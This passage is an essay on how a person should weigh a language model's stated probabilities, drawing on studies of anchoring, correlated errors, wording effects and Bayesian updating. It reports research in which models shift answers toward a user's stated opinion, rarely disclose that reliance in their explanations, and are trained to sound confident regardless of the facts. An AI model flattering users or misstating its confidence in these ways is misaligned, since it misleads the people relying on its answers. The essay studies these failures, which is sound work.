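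A rational adviser might also answer 70% because he trusted her judgement and had no evidence of his own. If he had further evidence and answered 85%, that figure would already take her opinion into account, so she should adopt it. Multiplying the odds would instead take her to 93%.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate flattery from this kind of reasonable updating. They gave models some evidence and asked for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end. They then added that either a named person or the user ("I") believed the outcome would occur. The table gives the average shift in log odds from the models' answers before an opinion was added. A shift of s multiplies the odds by e^s, and the last column applies the shift from the user's opinion to an answer of 50%.

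| Model | Shift when a third person holds the opinion | Shift when the user holds it | Where 50% would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.152 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.398 | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.161 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B after extra training | 0.657 | 0.776 | 68% |

Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift also occurred when somebody else held the opinion, so little of it was special deference to the user. But the total shift is what matters for the woman, because her opinion affects the model's answer either way. The extra training in the last row used the model's most consistent probability estimates. It almost removed the difference between the effects of the user's opinion and a third person's, but the user's opinion still had a large effect.

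The models in the table are small or old by 2026 standards, and the added opinions were beliefs stated without a percentage. The woman also can't correct for an echo by subtracting a standard amount. *SWAY* (2026) scored how far models lean towards a position that the wording of a question presupposes. The average score was positive on all three datasets. But for one type of phrasing on debate questions, a Claude Sonnet model's score fell from 0.17 with weakly committed wording to −0.53 with strongly committed wording, which means it then leaned away from the presupposed position.

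A number in the prompt can influence a model's estimate even if nobody presents it as an opinion, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), higher numbers generally raised the estimates of six models, with a median difference of about 7 percentage points. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports Owusu and Feldman's finding that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, but remain susceptible when their confidence is low, even if they are accurate. A user who includes her own figure in a question therefore runs a greater risk of getting it back when the model is unsure.

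An echo can also make the answer worse. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared models' forecasts of company earnings with and without the analysts' consensus in the prompt. Including the consensus raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also raised the average error against the earnings companies later reported.

The woman can leave her own figure out of the prompt, but the model may find the same figure elsewhere. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that training data and search results may contain prediction-market forecasts, which a model can copy. A small departure from the market price may not be independent evidence either. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), Llama 4 Scout had market data but rarely stated extreme probabilities, even when market prices were close to 0% or 100%. If such a model writes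 "90%" whenever the market is at 97%, its lower figure is no evidence against the event.

### Repetition and shared errors

Suppose a user has a credence of 50% in a claim and asks a model about it in five separate conversations, and the model writes "80%" each time. If she treats these as five independent reports, she multiplies her odds by 4 five times and gets 1,024 to 1. If all five reports repeat the same information, she should multiply by 4 only once, which gives a credence of 80%.

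Repeated sampling can still be useful, because the first answer may have been a fluke. Suppose training leaves the model leaning either towards E or against it, and that it leans the right way 80% of the time. If it leans towards E, it writes "80%" in nine samples out of ten. If it leans against E, it does so in one out of ten. One report of "80%" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. Two such reports have a ratio of 3.8, and five have a ratio of almost exactly 4. Further samples can't raise the ratio above 4, because they are evidence about E only through what they show about the model's leaning. Someone who already knows the leaning gets no further evidence about E from the samples.

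Estimates requested in a single reply are even less independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that a keen hiker who keeps a list of birds drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model wrote 2% when asked for one probability. When asked for five with weights, it wrote 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. Someone who started at even odds and treated the five as independent reports would multiply their odds and get about 600 million to 1 against.

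If the user asks again in the same conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the prompt. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses neutral follow-up questions to separate the effect of a model's own earlier answers from deference to the user.

Asking a model about related facts gives information about how firmly it holds an answer that sampling the same answer again does not. Xu and colleagues used misleading prompts to overturn answers that a model had given correctly 30 times out of 30, and they also tested whether models knew related facts. One of the overturned answers was that Marcelo Viana had been the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and related questions might cover the rest of his career. When other supposed agents in the prompt pushed a wrong answer, one Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points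 on questions where it knew the related facts best and by 28.8 points where it knew them least.

The user might instead ask a different model. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so when they agree the odds are 16 to 1 that they are right. If they are instead both wrong on 12, they are both right on 72, and the odds fall to 6 to 1. If they make all the same errors, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for one model alone, so the second model's answer adds no evidence.

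How often this happens depends on the pair. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) took five samples from each model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It paired the samples of two models, excluded pairings in which both were right, and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. This share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 across four pairs of models. It would be 12/28, or 0.43, in the example with 12 shared errors. The measure also depends on how often each model is wrong, so it does not isolate dependence.

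Even when every model gets a question wrong, the official answer may be mistaken. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions, on which none of the 37 models chose the official answer. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of them the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. On most of the 160 questions, however, the official answer was right.

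### Wording

A model may also give different figures depending on how a user asks for its confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested this with short descriptions of scenes, each paired with a statement about the scene and a further sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water festival nearby should weaken that conclusion.

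Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The models gave a probability without the extra sentence and, in separate conversations, one with it. When the sentence began "Here is something else you learned", the probability moved in the expected direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. When it began "Someone said that", the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the 15 combinations.

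Some reduction is reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence than something one has learned. But in the three models Jhang examined most closely, the second wording also made the probability move the wrong way more often. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of these moves rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. A listener who merely gave the sentence less weight would move in the same direction, but less far.

The effect of the answer's form is easier to interpret, because the form adds no information about the scene. Jhang compared asking for one probability with asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. The next table gives the share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95%, and the average movement in the expected direction.

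| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so the study can't show which form gives better figures. On problems with known answers in Jhang's other study, asking a model to attach weights to its five estimates raised its average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for the estimates alone. Using or ignoring the weights in the same reply changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights had changed the estimates themselves.

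The wording of the prompt also affects stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and asked for "confidence" instead of "probability". It found that stated confidence was not very robust to these changes, although larger models were steadier. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answer as either the model's own or the user's, and found that models were overconfident when the answer was presented as their own. Asking a model to review "your answer" is therefore not a neutral way to get a second opinion.

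A stated confidence can still be evidence, but its likelihood ratio depends on the model and on how it is asked. Suppose a model answering a direct question writes "95%" for 30% of true statements and 10% of false ones, which gives a ratio of 3. When the same model is asked for five estimates, they average 95% for 6% of true statements and 1% of false ones, which gives a ratio of 6. If somebody passes on the "95%" without the prompt, and the two ways of asking are equally likely, the ratio is 0.18/0.055, or about 3.3.

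*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models turned phrases such as "likely" into numbers, and gave the same phrase a higher probability when they thought the accompanying statement was true. So if a user asks a model what a forecaster meant by "likely", the number she gets may include the model's opinion of the forecast. She should not combine that number with the model's own forecast as if the two were independent.

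### Reasons

Models often give an argument with the number. If the user can read the argument and check it, the number may seem superfluous.

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, discusses a similar question about a person's own judgement. When a rational person judges from some evidence that a claim is true, other people may reasonably treat her judgement as support for the claim. But she would be counting the same evidence twice if she added her judgement to it. We can avoid this by holding either that the evidence screens off the judgement or that the judgement screens off the evidence. Fingerprints, for example, are evidence that a suspect was at the scene of a crime, but they add nothing to the case against him once a detective knows he was there. On the second view, the person's evidence likewise adds no further support for the claim once she has made her judgement.

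David Christensen's example of a tired doctor seems to favour the second view. The doctor makes a diagnosis and then learns she has been awake for 36 hours. Christensen thinks she should become less confident in her diagnosis, even though the patient's symptoms have not changed. Weatherson says this would make sense if the doctor's judgement had replaced the symptoms as her evidence. He thinks she may instead be entitled to her diagnosis but still have a duty to check it before acting.

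Weatherson also gives a case in which relying on the judgement alone would be dangerous. Doctors 12 hours into a shift are usually too cautious. Helen has been on duty for 12 hours and thinks that a drug would probably help her patient, but that she should do tests first because it might be harmful. If her judgement were all she had to go on, she should correct for her likely excess of caution and prescribe the drug at once. He regards this as terrible medicine, because the symptoms still show that the drug might do harm.

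His other main objection is a regress. If a judgement replaces the evidence, a second judgement based on the first should replace the first, and so on. One reply is that a rational person makes only judgements she would keep on reflection. Weatherson answers with a slightly overconfident judge of baseball games. When her credence is x, the credence she ought to have is

y = x + sin(2πx)/50.

If her credence is 75%, for example, it ought to be 73%. Only credences of 0%, 50% and 100% need no correction, but it would be absurd to limit her to those three when she knows that the home team is stronger and that stronger teams sometimes lose.

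She could also correct her first judgement once and then stop. Weatherson sees no good reason to stop there instead of at the original evidence, but a record of past games could supply one. If her team won 73% of the games in which her first figure was 75%, the record gives her a reason to change 75% to 73%, but no reason to correct the 73% again. Similarly, a user who corrects a model's stated confidence using a record of its past answers has no reason from that record to correct the result again.

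How much the argument screens off the model's stated confidence depends on how well that user can check it. If it is a short proof and she is certain she has followed it correctly, it screens off the number completely. Usually, though, she could have missed something. Suppose an answer is 80% likely to be right, and she accepts 98% of the arguments for right answers and 10% of those for wrong ones. Accepting the argument raises her credence to 97.5%. If the model also states a confidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, her credence rises to 98.7%. Without the argument, the same number would have raised it from 80% to 89%. Even the small gain after checking disappears if the model's confidence also stays high when it makes the errors she misses.

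If she can't judge the argument at all, she has to rely mainly on the model's stated confidence. A fluent argument is little evidence that the answer is right if the model writes equally fluent ones for wrong answers.

The written argument may also omit what led to the answer. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), only 1.5% of models' explanations mentioned that the answer depended on a user's suggestion. People then read explanations without being told whether the model had received a wrong suggestion. They were more likely to change their minds after an explanation based on a wrong suggestion than after one based on no suggestion if they were not shown the model's confidence, but less likely to if they were. So the stated confidence helped even readers who had the argument, although the study describes this only as a trend.

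### Learning that the model was trained to sound sure

Suppose the woman did not give her own opinion, and the model wrote "90%". She later learns T, that the developer trained the model to sound confident regardless of the facts. Learning T removes her reason to expect rain without giving her a reason to expect a dry day, as with the shopper who discovers the lamp.

On Friday, before she asked the model, her credence in rain was 0.5 and her credence in T was 0.2. She thought the two were independent. The table shows how often she would expect the model to write "90%" over 1,000 such questions.

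| | Ordinary model | Model trained to sound sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 180 of 400 | 60 of 100 | 240 of 500 |
| No rain | 20 of 400 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 500 |

It rained in 240 of the 320 cases in which the model wrote "90%", so M should raise her credence in rain to 75%. Her credence in cancellation becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.625. M also raises her credence in T from 20% to 120/320, or 37.5%, because a model trained to sound sure writes "90%" more often.

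When she learns T, only the 120 cases in the middle column remain. It rained in half of them, so her credence in rain should return to 50% and her credence in cancellation to 45%. She gets this result if her algebra contains M as well as rain and T, and she conditionalises on M and then on T.

Suppose she had instead recorded only her new credence of 75% in rain and applied Jeffrey's rule to the partition of rain and no rain. Her credence in T would have stayed at 20% when she heard the report. Rain and T would still be independent, so learning T would leave her at 75% in rain and 62.5% in cancellation.

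Adding the proposition "my credence in rain is now 75%" would help only if nothing but the model's "90%" could have given her that credence. If a radio forecast could have too, the proposition would not show whether T was relevant. She needs to remember what the model wrote, and preferably which model it was and how she asked.

The exact figure also matters. If the training had only raised the model's figures by a predictable amount, she could correct for that, but her credence of 75% alone would not be enough to do so.

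A user also can't tell from the purpose of the training how much it harmed the model's calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model to agree with users and measured its confidence from token probabilities. Despite the title, the model's calibration error was only 0.006 higher than the original model's, and chance could easily explain the difference. A user who learns of such training should look for a new record of the model's answers before she decides that its stated confidence is worthless.
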